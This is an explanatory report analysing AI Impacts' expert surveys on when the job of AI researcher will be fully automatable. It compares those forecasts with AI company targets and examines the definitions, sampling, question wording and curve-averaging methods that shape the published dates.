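# Expert surveys that place AI researcher among the last jobs to be automated

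## The question and its terms

Automating AI research means using AI systems to do the work of the people who develop them. Forecasts of when machines will be able to do all of that work differ by many decades. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed machine learning researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and asked them when machines could take over the jobs of truck driver, retail salesperson, surgeon and AI researcher. The respondents put their own job last by a wide margin. In the 2016 survey, median estimates ranged by region from 10 to 13 years for truck drivers and from 80 to 124 years for AI researchers (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*).

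Many people at the companies that build the leading models expect AI research to be automated much sooner than these surveys suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher. In 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called such a system "a few years away" (quoted in Chan, Padarath and colleagues, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, 2026).

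The two groups disagree partly about how fast AI will improve. But they are also, to some extent, forecasting different events, so it is hard to tell how much they disagree without looking at what AI Impacts asked.

### What the surveys count as automation

The questions about occupations depend on the term *fully automatable*. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the questionnaire that respondents filled in, counts an occupation as fully automatable once unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than people can. A machine does not meet this definition if it needs a person to steer it or check its output, if it does excellent work but costs twice as much as a worker, or if it is cheap but does slightly worse work than a person.

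The cost condition could matter for AI research. OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 the heaviest tenth of agent users in its research organization were each using more than $7,000 of computation a day at list prices, or about $1.75 million over 250 working days. Those researchers were working alongside the agents, so this isn't the price of replacing them, but it does suggest that a machine able to do the job won't automatically be cheaper than a person.

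*High-level machine intelligence*, or HLMI, applies the same test to tasks and exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues adapted the definition from an earlier expert survey that asked about a machine able to do most human jobs "at least as well" as a typical person. They changed "most" to "every", replaced "at least as well" with "better", and added the condition on cost. They point out that surveys using the looser definition should produce earlier dates, other things being equal.

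*Full automation of labor*, or FAOL, arrives when every occupation is fully automatable. If $T_j$ is the date at which occupation $j$ becomes fully automatable, then

$$T_{\text{FAOL}} = \max_j T_j$$

so AI researcher can't come later than FAOL. The link to HLMI is slightly weaker. If an occupation is nothing more than a bundle of tasks, then once machines beat people at every task they also beat people at every occupation, and AI researcher should come no later than HLMI. That ordering would hold in every possible future, so it should hold for the 50% dates too.

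The average survey answers are inconsistent with each other. In 2016 the aggregate forecast, the average of all respondents' probability curves, gave HLMI a 50% chance within 45 years, while respondents from every listed region gave 80 years or more for AI researcher. Individual respondents need not have been inconsistent, because AI Impacts asked different people about HLMI and about occupations. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the 2025 report on the two later surveys, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues call the similar gap between HLMI and FAOL surprising and say they don't know its cause. One possibility they raise is that respondents don't see tasks and occupations as so closely connected. Someone might think, for instance, that a job involves more than the tasks one could list for it.

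AI Impacts used a weaker standard for narrow milestones such as folding laundry. A task is "feasible" if one of the best-resourced labs could get a machine to do it in less than a year if it chose to. This standard sets no limit on cost, so a forecast that a task will soon be feasible is weak evidence of when an occupation made up of such tasks will be fully automatable.

### What is possible and what people adopt

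AI Impacts also told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human. Its example was jury service, where a court wants a person no matter how well a machine might weigh the evidence.

An occupation can be fully automatable in the surveys' sense before anyone loses a job. Suppose a supermarket could run its checkouts without staff, at lower cost and with fewer mistakes, but the owner keeps the cashiers because regular customers like them. If machines could do the same for cashiers' work in general, "cashier" is already fully automatable. Now suppose a shop across the road has replaced most of its cashiers with self-service machines but kept one attendant to clear the errors. Those machines don't meet the definition, because they still need human help.

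The same distinction applies to research. *How close is AI to taking my job*, by a researcher at Epoch AI, an organization that tracks AI progress, gives dated probabilities that AI will complete tasks from the author's own work, such as rebuilding the web interface of an economic model. The author adds that making these forecasts is not the same as expecting to lose the job by early 2029. *What will be left for us to work on?*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, divides the path from an invention to a changed workplace into four stages: models gain a capability, developers build products around it, people begin to use the products, and organizations restructure.

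A survey date refers to an early point on the path from feasibility to adoption. If respondents followed the instruction to consider only feasibility, slow adoption can't explain why they put AI researcher so late. It's hard to know whether they all did, since separating feasibility from adoption takes some effort.

In AI research, the delay between automation becoming possible and being adopted may be short, because the companies that build the tools also employ the researchers. OpenAI says that until June 2026, AI agents in its research organization ran for fewer total hours than humans worked. By mid-August, the agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday.

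### What an AI researcher does

AI Impacts listed "AI researcher" among "present-day occupations" and gave no job description, so each respondent had to supply one.

Most accounts of AI research describe a loop. A researcher chooses a question, such as whether a new training technique improves performance or why a model behaves oddly on some test. The researcher then designs an experiment that could answer it, writes and debugs the code, and collects the data. Running the experiment can be as simple as starting a program, but Chan and colleagues note that a large training run means spreading the work over many machines, watching for signs of failure and intervening while it runs. The researcher then reads the results, which usually suggest the next question, and at some point writes them up for colleagues or for publication.

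These parts take very different amounts of time. Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, asked eight researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities to describe their work. Six stressed planning and coming up with hypotheses, but from their descriptions, this seemed quick compared with carrying out the ideas. All eight said that engineering and debugging could take a lot of time, and this work remained a core part of the job even for those who had become more senior. One had spent at least a month implementing variants of a single component of a language model.

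Those interviews are from 2024, and the division of labor has changed a lot since. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged that May. People there increasingly direct and review the work. The job that "present-day occupation" refers to therefore keeps changing. The one a respondent pictured in 2016 or 2022 was mostly writing and debugging code by hand, and at some companies that job has largely gone.

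The most detailed breakdown of AI research into tasks so far is Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a database that economists use to split about 1,000 American occupations into tasks. Its closest entry to AI researcher begins with analyzing problems "to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything in the field. Epoch AI wrote its own list of more than sixty tasks in six groups: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. The list covers work at a leading AI company, so it includes maintaining large computer clusters and keeping products stable for customers.

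A university researcher might not call either of those AI research, and 82% of the respondents to the 2016 survey worked in academia. Many of them probably pictured a job with more ideas and less engineering than the one a company means when it talks about automating its research, though nobody asked them what they were picturing. If ideas are harder to automate, that would push the survey dates later.

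### Help, most of the work, all of the work

"Automating AI research" can mean at least three things:

- AI helps with the work. It speeds up some parts, while a person drives and reviews everything.
- AI does most of the work. It takes a broad request and carries out most of what follows, while people choose the directions and judge the results.
- AI does all of the work, including the choice of what to study. At this point it could design and train its own successor without people, which Anthropic and others call recursive self-improvement.

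Epoch AI rates individual tasks on a finer scale that covers the same range, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement).

The surveys ask only about full automation of the occupation, while company statements often concern partial automation. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", it meant a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. Even the automated researcher planned for 2028 "can work under human supervision". OpenAI could meet that target on time without making the occupation fully automatable in the surveys' sense.

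This explains some of the gap between the two sets of forecasts, but probably not most of it. Someone who accepted both a 2028 date for a supervised AI researcher and a survey date around the end of the century for an unaided one would have to think that getting from the first to the second takes about seventy years.

The last stretch does matter a good deal for the speed of progress. Anthropic invokes Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about processes in which only some steps get faster. If AI takes over a fraction $p$ of the work and does it $s$ times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

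$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If half the work is automated, the speed-up cannot exceed a factor of 2, however fast the AI is. The limit rises to 10 with 90% automated and to 100 with 99%. These limits assume that the steps happen one after another and that the human part takes as long as before, so they are only rough. But Anthropic has already run into this effect, since human review of code became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of it. When AI does all the work, human speed no longer limits the speed-up, and the supply of computing power becomes the main limit.

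### Why the order matters

AI research is the only one of the four occupations whose automation could bring forward the automation of the others. Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI software, the better software makes the systems more capable, and the more capable systems find further improvements. As many copies could work in parallel, day and night, as the available computers can run. If AI research is automated early, other jobs may follow quickly, leaving workers and governments less time to retrain, legislate or notice mistakes. People would have years of warning if the work of drivers, shop staff and surgeons changed first. The strength of the feedback is open to dispute. Shortages of computing power could weaken it, and Anthropic points out that learning what a drug does over decades of use takes decades, however intelligent the researcher. When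 AI Impacts asked whether such a loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, the median answer in both 2022 and 2023 was "about even chance". CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that some observers see the present use of AI in research as evidence that fully automated AI research is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

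### The three groups of forecasters

The first group is the published researchers AI Impacts surveyed. They qualified by having a paper at a leading AI conference or, for the 2023 survey, in one leading journal. They know the technology firsthand, but Grace and colleagues caution that they are experts in AI research, not forecasting. Only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI might arrive.

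Company insiders are the staff and leaders of the firms that build the most capable models. They can see unreleased systems and internal data on how much those systems help, but they also have products to sell and investors to persuade. They overlap with the surveyed researchers because company staff publish at the same conferences. In the 2016 survey, 21% of respondents worked in industry.

Superforecasters are generalists whom researchers select for their record of accurate predictions, mostly on subjects other than AI. The case for consulting them comes from studies in which subject experts forecast badly. In one long-running study of political predictions, which Grace and colleagues cite against their own method, experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. Superforecasters' answers can also differ widely from those of specialists. In a 2022 forecasting exercise, 88 superforecasters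 gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the AI experts gave 3%.

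## The AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts has asked machine learning researchers almost the same questions three times. The number of respondents grew from a few hundred to a few thousand, but each time only a minority gave dates for the automation of occupations, including their own.

### Who took part

For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues wrote to people who had published the year before at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. The 2022 survey covered the same two conferences, but AI Impacts wrote to only a random half of the authors because it was sharing its list with another survey. In 2023 it added three conferences, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

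| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conferences and journals | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| People contacted | 1,634 | about 4,271 | 18,459 |
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Answers to the HLMI question | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| Answers to the FAOL question | 97 | 202 | 774 |

The last two rows exclude invalid answers for 2022 and 2023, but not for 2016. A respondent is anyone who answered at least one question, so the totals include people who stopped partway. 73% of respondents finished the survey in 2022, and 95% did in 2023.

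Respondents to the 2023 survey received $50 each, or could send the money to a charity. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes an earlier trial in which AI Impacts offered the payment to one random group of 1,003 researchers and nothing to another group of the same size. The first group responded at a much higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone, including the second group. The survey took a median of 16 minutes, so the payment works out at almost $190 an hour.

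Paying people is one way to reach researchers who have no special interest in the future of AI. AI Impacts also kept the invitations vague, describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". This can't have worked perfectly, since the emails linked to the earlier surveys, which anyone curious could look up.

A response rate of 15% is ordinary for a mailing of this size, and it matters less than whether the people who replied think differently from those who didn't. For 2023, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person on the list, and women and industry researchers were also under-represented. Citation counts made no significant difference to the dates people gave for HLMI, but respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected it 11 years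 earlier than the rest. These checks concern HLMI, so they are only indirectly reassuring about the dates for AI researcher.

### Which questions each person saw

To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gave each person a random selection of questions. Some were asked when HLMI would arrive, while others received a block of questions about occupations, the only place the four named jobs appeared. Of the 2,778 respondents in 2023, 774 gave a usable answer to the FAOL question at the end of that block. So the 2023 date for AI researcher comes from roughly 28% of the respondents, and the 2016 date from about a hundred people.

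The occupation block began with the definition of "fully automatable". Respondents then gave dates for the four jobs, which AI Impacts (2022) listed in the order truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher. Next, they named an existing occupation they expected to be among the last to become fully automatable and gave a date for it. The FAOL question came after these steps. Respondents who were asked about HLMI did not go through any of them.

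Respondents gave three answers for each forecast. Half gave the number of years until the chance of the event reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that it would happen by each of three fixed dates, a wording that tends to produce later forecasts. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The aggregate forecast is the year in which the average curve reached 50%, which may not be a year that any respondent gave.

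In 2023 AI Impacts discarded about 8% of the answers to the timing questions, mostly because they were incomplete or gave a lower probability for a later year. An event can't be less likely to have happened by 2050 than by 2040, so respondents who gave such probabilities had probably misread the question. AI Impacts kept answers such as "never" and entered them as 100 million years.

### The dates

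Grace and colleagues give exact years for HLMI and FAOL in all three surveys. For the occupations, they give exact overall years only for 2016, and only for three of the four jobs. The 2022 and 2023 dates appear as points on a chart, so the ranges below follow from the order of those points and from what Grace and colleagues write about which dates moved.

| Year with a 50% chance | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
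|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 2027 | later than in 2023 | about 2035 |
| Retail salesperson | 2031 | later than in 2023 | between 2031 and 2035 |
| Surgeon | 2053 | later than in 2023 | after 2053 |
| AI researcher | 2096 to 2140, by region | earlier than in 2016, later than in 2023 | between 2053 and 2116 |
| HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Grace and colleagues' 2025 report gives the 2016 survey's forecast date for full automation of labor (FAOL) as 2136 in its text and 2138 in its table. The original report gives 120 years in its abstract and 122 in its body, so 2136 probably comes from rounding.

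The 2016 range for AI researcher is wide partly because the regional groups were small. If the people who answered the occupation questions had the same backgrounds as the whole sample, there were about 25 to 30 respondents from each of the three regions. Respondents educated in Asia gave the earliest dates for truck driver, surgeon and retail salesperson, but those educated in Europe gave the earliest date for AI researcher, at 80 years, compared with 109 for Asia and 124 for North America. The Asian group's date for AI researcher was also five years later than its date for FAOL, which is inconsistent because FAOL by definition includes every occupation. The estimates are too noisy to identify a particular decade more precisely than "around the end of the century or later".

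In 2016, the forecast dates for truck driver, retail salesperson and surgeon were all earlier than the date for HLMI, as the definitions require. By 2023, the HLMI date had moved to 2047, while the date for surgeon was still later than 2053. So AI researcher is no longer the only named job that respondents expect to be automated after machines are better than people at everything. Whatever makes respondents give early dates for "every task" and late dates for particular jobs also affects their forecasts for at least one other job.

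The 2023 survey also contained three tasks that come close to an AI researcher's daily work. Around 250 people gave estimates for each. In every case the machine gets a short instruction or a published study and has to manage without further human input:

- It downloads an open language model and trains it further, so that it does better on some chosen test. Respondents gave this an even chance by 2028.
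- It replicates a study from a leading machine learning conference. The 50% date was 12 years away, in 2035.
- It takes a research question, runs a study that helps to answer it, and writes a paper good enough for a leading conference. Grace and colleagues report a 50% date 19 years away, in 2042.

The date for AI researcher is at least a decade later than the last of these. Part of that difference must come from the weaker standard for tasks, which ignores cost. The tasks also leave out some of the job. In the third task, for example, somebody else has already chosen the research question.

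AI Impacts also estimated the timing of human-level AI by asking respondents which area of AI they had worked in longest, how long they had worked in it, and how much of the distance to human-level ability the area had covered in that time. If each area continued at the same pace, the median one would reach human-level ability in 19 years. That is fairly close to the 24 years for HLMI and far below the 93 years for FAOL. It may well be too long, because 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area. The estimate doesn't give a date for the automation of AI researcher, because an area such as speech recognition isn't an occupation. But simple extrapolation from researchers' own experience puts human-level ability in the median area well before the next century.

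### Last of four jobs

AI researcher came last of four occupations, but the surveys don't show where it would rank among the 1,000 or so in O\*NET. They contain no automation dates for nurses, judges, electricians or chief executives. Respondents could have believed that half of all jobs would outlast AI researcher and still have produced the same ranking of the four.

The only other evidence on this point comes from the question that asked respondents to name a job they thought would be automated late. In 2016, among respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities, the median time to a 50% chance of automation was 50 years for AI researcher and 100 years for the job they had named, according to AI Impacts. The 10% and 90% answers were 25 and 100 years for AI researcher, and 50 and 200 years for the named job. Many of these respondents therefore probably had in mind an occupation that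 would take much longer to automate than their own.

For 2023, Grace and colleagues sorted the answers into O\*NET's broad families of occupations. The most common were:

| Family of occupations | Answers |
|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 91 |
| Life, physical and social science | 77 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 56 |
| Management | 49 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 39 |

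This somewhat supports the idea that respondents see AI research as one of the last jobs to be automated. The most common job family in the table is the one an AI researcher would belong to, and the second most common consists largely of scientists. Together they make up more than half of the answers, which suggests that many respondents consider research in general, including AI research, hard to automate.

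But 91 answers aren't many when 774 people went on to answer the next question. The family includes programmers, statisticians and network administrators as well as computer scientists, so it's unclear how many of the 91 had AI researchers in mind. The order of the questions also makes the number harder to interpret, because everyone had just given a date for AI researcher. This may have prompted some people to name that job again or a similar one, while others may have looked for a different job because they had already dealt with that one. AI Impacts could have avoided this problem by asking for the last job first.

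The surveys provide less evidence than the phrase "among the last jobs" implies. AI researchers expect their work to be automated later than driving, selling and surgery, and a fair number of respondents would put technical or scientific work among the last to be automated. However, neither result ranks AI research against the rest of the economy.

### The question people skipped

Respondents could leave almost any question blank, but in 2023, on average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. The lowest rate was 90.3%, for the version of the AI researcher question that asks for a number of years.

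Grace and colleagues don't say why. This was the only job on the list that every respondent knew firsthand, so unfamiliarity wasn't the reason. Knowing the job may have made it harder to settle on a number or to decide what "AI researcher" covers. Some of those who left it blank may have thought the answer was "never" and not realized they could write that.

The missing answers could move the date, but only within limits. Suppose that everyone who skipped the question believed AI research would never be fully automatable. With $F(t)$ as the average probability among those who did answer, the average for the whole group would be

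$$0.903 \times F(t)$$

which reaches 50% when $F(t)$ is about 55%. If they had all expected it almost immediately, the whole group would reach 50% when $F(t)$ is about 45%. So the true 50% date for this version lies somewhere between the years in which the published curve passes 45% and 55%. With answers as spread out as these, that could be a matter of some years in either direction. It isn't enough to turn a forecast for late in the century into one for the next decade.

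### What changed between the surveys

From 2016 to 2022, the HLMI date barely changed, while the FAOL date became 26 years later. Fewer than a hundred people answered the FAOL question in 2016, so some of that shift may be due to chance. In the roughly 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the HLMI date became 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48 years earlier. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in that period, which probably contributed to the change.

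Measured from the year of each survey, the forecast time to HLMI fell from 37 years to 24, and to FAOL from 142 years to 93, a reduction of about a third in each case.

Grace and colleagues tested the changes among people who gave years for fixed probabilities. They compared trimmed means, averages that leave out the most extreme answers at both ends, so that a few people who write "never" or "10,000 years" can't decide the result.

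| | Fall in the estimate, 2022 to 2023 (years) | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.4 |
| Retail salesperson | 3.5 | 1.0 to 5.9 |
| Surgeon | 5.9 | 0.3 to 11.6 |
| HLMI | 12.5 | 7.6 to 17.4 |
| AI researcher | 21.8 | 8.6 to 35.1 |
| Late job of the respondent's choice | 31.7 | 4.5 to 59.0 |
| FAOL | 37.5 | 13.1 to 62.0 |

The forecast for AI researcher fell by about 22 years, far more than for any of the other three named jobs. The interval is wide, but even its lower end is a fall of almost nine years between surveys little more than a year apart. The addition of new conferences doesn't explain the fall. Grace and colleagues compared people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with those who had published only elsewhere, and the two groups' dates for AI researcher differed by less than half a year.

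The estimate for AI researcher may have fallen because respondents expected every milestone sooner. If they cut every estimate by a third, as the HLMI and FAOL results suggest, an event about 65 years away would come 22 years closer, a larger drop in years than for nearer events. Respondents may also have changed their minds about AI research in particular, because the new systems could write code and prose, which is much closer to an AI researcher's work than to a truck driver's.

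The estimate for truck driver doesn't fit that simple explanation. A cut of a third would have taken about four years off an estimate of 12 or 13 years, and the interval in the table rules out a fall that large. So there was probably a general shortening that didn't extend to driving. The interval for AI researcher, 9 to 35 years, is too wide to tell whether that estimate fell by a larger proportion than the rest.

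The 2022 and 2023 surveys give later automation dates than the 2016 survey for truck driver, retail salesperson and surgeon, but an earlier date for AI researcher. Respondents in 2016 expected truck driving to be automatable in 11 years, and respondents in 2023 expected it in about 12. The 2023 respondents still put AI researcher last, but by a smaller margin than in 2016.

The aggregate forecast for HLMI reached a 10% chance by 2025 in the 2016 survey and by 2027 in the 2023 survey. For FAOL, the 10% date was 2036 in the 2016 survey, 2050 in 2022 and 2037 in 2023. The 10% dates were therefore slightly later in 2023 than in 2016, although the 50% dates were earlier. The 2023 respondents thought full automation was more likely in the long run than the 2016 respondents had, but no more likely in the next few years.

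The respondents also mostly differed from survey to survey. The number of AI researchers grew quickly over the period, and someone who published in 2022 may not have been in the field in 2016. A change in the average can therefore come from newcomers with different views as well as from people revising their own. This effect could be large between 2016 and 2022, but it is a less plausible explanation for the change between 2022 and 2023, because the field had less time to turn over.

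### Would automated research speed up progress tenfold?

Each survey also contained questions about an "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration of progress once AI does the research. In one version, respondents judged how likely it was that the argument for a tenfold speed-up within five years was broadly correct.

The median answer in 2023 was "about even chance", but answers varied widely. Of the 299 people who saw this question, 29% thought the argument likely or quite likely to be correct, 24% chose "about even chance", and 47% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. The same three groups were 33%, 21% and 46% in 2022, and AI Impacts gives 29%, 22% and 49% for 2016. Opinion on the feedback loop hardly changed between 2022 and 2023, even though the predicted dates for HLMI and FAOL moved earlier by more than a decade.

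Other respondents estimated the probability that technological improvement would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, once HLMI exists. In all three surveys, the median was 20% for the first two years after HLMI and 80% for the first thirty. The typical respondent therefore expected a very large acceleration after HLMI, but not immediately.

The forecast dates for occupations are hard to reconcile with a fast feedback loop, in which automating AI research speeds up AI progress. In 2016, European respondents put 51 years between the automation of AI researchers and full automation of labor (FAOL), and North Americans put 45. If progress became ten times faster, 45 years of it would take four and a half. Gaps this long make sense only if the loop is weak or slow to start, or if the last jobs are hard to automate for reasons that faster research wouldn't address.

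AI Impacts assigned the two sets of questions separately, so perhaps no one respondent holds both views. But roughly half of those who saw the argument gave it at least an even chance. If the people who estimated when occupations would be automated had similar opinions, quite a few of them must have given dates that take little account of an argument they thought had a fair chance of being right. They may never have connected the two, since none of the occupation questions mentions that automating AI research could affect how soon machines can do everything else.

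## How wording and averaging move the dates

AI Impacts randomly assigned its respondents to different wordings of the same forecasts. Each group had hundreds of people, so the groups should hold much the same views about AI, and a large difference between their answers has to come from the wording.

### Naming a year or naming a probability

Everyone who forecast a date got one of two wordings throughout the survey. The fixed-probabilities wording names a probability and asks how many years it will take to reach it, while the fixed-years wording names a number of years and asks for the probability. In 2023, 875 people answered the HLMI question in the fixed-probabilities wording, and their aggregate forecast reached 50% after 17 years. Another 837 people answered in the fixed-years wording, and their forecast took 34 years to reach 50%. Grace and colleagues also found later dates with the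 fixed-years wording in 2016 and 2022.

The group given one wording answered 2040, and the group given the other answered 2057. Grace and colleagues don't know which wording is more accurate, so they compromised by giving the two equal weight, which produced the published date of 2047.

The dates for occupations shift in the same way. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyzed the public data from the 2023 survey, using retail salesperson as an example. When asked how likely the job was to be automated by 2043, the median respondent gave a 50% chance. Asking instead for the year when the chance would reach 50% produced earlier dates, with about 85% of respondents giving 2043 or earlier.

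For AI researcher, Grace and colleagues chart only the combined forecast. If the two wordings also produce forecasts that differ by a factor of two for this job, a combined date 60 years away would correspond to about 40 years in one group and 85 in the other.

It isn't clear why the wording matters so much. The numbers in the question may act as hints. "Within ten years" sounds soon, so people could give it a low probability, while people asked for a number of years may choose a familiar round one. The median answers for HLMI in the fixed-probabilities group were 5, 20 and 50 years.

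In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Katja Grace, who led the surveys, lists inconsistent answers first among the surveys' serious limitations. AI Impacts also warns that much of the data from a 2019 follow-up by other researchers isn't directly comparable with its own, partly because those researchers changed the definition of HLMI.

### Every task or every job

Asking about occupations instead of tasks has a much larger effect: in 2023 it moved the 50% date from 2047 to 2116. The gap is there before any averaging of curves, as the median answers in Adamczewski's tables show:

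| Median answer in 2023 | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation (FAOL) |
|---|---|---|
| Years to a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years to a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years to a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

The last row compares different periods because an early version of the survey contained a mistake, which AI Impacts kept so that results would stay comparable over time. The mistake makes the gap look smaller than it is, since the FAOL group gave a much lower probability even though it was asked about a period ten years longer.

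Readers mostly see the earlier date, which is the one for HLMI. Adamczewski checked 20 works that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

### The research tasks and the research job

Respondents also gave a later date for automating the job of AI researcher than for HLMI, and that date is hard to reconcile with their dates for the research tasks on the survey's list. They gave machines a 50% chance of replicating a published study to the standards of the ML Reproducibility Challenge by 2035, and of running a study and writing a conference paper by 2042. The 2042 date is at least a decade before the 50% date for the job.

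The second task calls for only one paper and comes with a ready-made question. The survey also contained a mathematical task without those two limits, in which the machine has to come up with theorems and prove them "routinely and autonomously" at the standard of the top journals. This is close to the job of a research mathematician, yet respondents put it 22 years away, in 2045, only three years later than the single machine learning paper. The two limits may therefore not be a strong reason to expect the job to take much longer.

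The comparison is rough because mathematics is a different field, but it suggests that regular output and the choice of problems add a few years to a forecast, not decades. If AI Impacts had listed "mathematician" as an occupation, respondents might well have given it a later date than 2045.

The HLMI date is also not entirely consistent with the dates for individual tasks. Respondents expected it to take 27 years before a machine could solve a problem from a list of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, three years longer than they gave for HLMI. The two dates don't strictly contradict each other, because a machine could be better than every mathematician and still fail at a problem none of them had solved. But some respondents may not have considered the hardest tasks they could think of before they dated "every task".

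### What could explain the gap

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. The experiment can't identify the cause because the two sets of questions differ in several ways at once, and random assignment shows only the combined effect of those differences.

One difference is an assumption. AI Impacts told the HLMI group, and only that group, to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". People in the occupation group were free to allow for a war or a collapse that stopped research. It's possible to work out roughly how likely they would have to think this was. In Adamczewski's recalculation, the FAOL forecast reaches 20% in 2051, when the HLMI forecast is already above 50%. If $d$ is the probability of a disruption that prevents automation, and nothing else separates the two forecasts, then

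$$0.2 > (1-d) \times 0.5, \quad\text{so}\quad d > 0.6$$

with the inequality slightly loose, since 0.2 is exact and the HLMI figure is a little more than 0.5.

Few people think science is more likely than not to collapse by mid-century. In the same survey, the mean probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe within 100 years was 14%. Other disasters would add to that, but hardly enough to reach 60% by 2051, so the assumption can explain at most a small part of the gap.

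The order of the questions is a more likely explanation. By the time people in the occupation group reached FAOL, they had already named and dated a job they thought especially hard to automate, and FAOL can't come before that date. If so, the HLMI date may be too early, because nobody had prompted the people who gave it to think of hard cases. Question order explains less about the date for AI researcher, which people gave before naming a hard job.

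People may also picture different things when they read "task" and "occupation". AI Impacts tested the questions by having people reason aloud, and based on that, Grace and colleagues think some respondents may include physical work when they imagine an occupation but not when they imagine a task. Others may have estimated when machines would be adopted, although they were told to consider only feasibility.

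Neither physical work nor slow adoption explains the late date for AI researcher very well. The job involves little physical work, while truck driving and retail sales involve plenty, and respondents put those only about 12 years away. Even installing the electrical wiring in a new house, which is almost entirely physical, was 17 years away. Replacing the world's truck drivers would also take time, but respondents don't seem to have added much for it.

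The remaining possibility is that respondents meant what they said, and believe a job contains more than the tasks one could list for it. For example, a researcher has to keep a project going for months and notice when it is no longer worth the effort. This fits the pattern across occupations, because driving a truck is close to a single task and research is much more open-ended. But anything a job requires can also be called a task, and HLMI covers every task. The belief is consistent with the HLMI date only if "task" means something short and well specified.

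Many respondents probably read it that way. If so, 2047 is their date for something weaker than the official definition of HLMI, and it would be a mistake to quote it as the year by which they expect machines to be able to do all human work. AI Impacts could test this by asking one group only about the job of AI researcher, and another about HLMI after the questions on particular jobs.

### From three answers to one curve

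The published dates also depend on how AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's three answers and averages the curves. It uses a gamma curve, which starts at zero and climbs smoothly toward 100%. Two numbers determine it: a shape $k$ and a scale $\theta$. For person $i$, the probability that the event has happened within $t$ years is

$$F_i(t)=\int_0^t \frac{x^{k_i-1}e^{-x/\theta_i}}{\Gamma(k_i)\,\theta_i^{k_i}}\,dx$$

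where $\Gamma$ is a standard function that makes the total come to 100%. The fitting procedure picks the $k_i$ and $\theta_i$ that make the squared differences between the curve and the person's three probabilities as small as possible. The aggregate forecast is the plain average of everyone's curves:

$$\bar F(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(t)$$

A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't match all three of a respondent's answers. Adamczewski found very poor fits for more than 15% of the answers examined. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cuts the chance of a longer wait from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5,000. But when Adamczewski used more flexible curves that match all three answers exactly, the aggregate hardly changed.

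Extrapolating beyond the last answer is a bigger concern. The fixed-years questions on occupations stop at 50 years. The one on AI researcher asks about 10, 20 and 50 years, so for anyone who gave less than 50% at 50 years, the 50% date is an extrapolation. For example, the median answers for FAOL in this wording were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. The gamma curve that best fits those answers reaches 50% after a little more than 150 years.

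### What "never" does to an average

An average of probabilities is sensitive to people who think an event won't happen at all. Suppose 40% of respondents say "never". Their curves stay at zero, so the aggregate reaches 50% only when

$$0.6 \times G(t) = 0.5$$

where $G(t)$ is the average probability among everybody else. That requires $G(t)$ to be about 83%. The majority has to be fairly sure that the event has happened before the aggregate gives it an even chance.

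To see what this does to the date, suppose that everyone else gives the same forecast, a gamma curve with shape 2 that reaches 50% after 25 years. The results for this invented group are:

| Share who say "never" | Average the others must reach | Aggregate 50% date | Median respondent's 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 25 years | 25 years |
| 20% | 62.5% | 32 years | 25 years |
| 40% | 83% | 48 years | 25 years |
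| 45% | 91% | 60 years | 25 years |
| 49% | 98% | 87 years | 25 years |

At 50%, there is no aggregate date. Over the first four-fifths of the table's range, the aggregate date moves by decades even though no respondent changes their view of when the event will happen if it happens.

 

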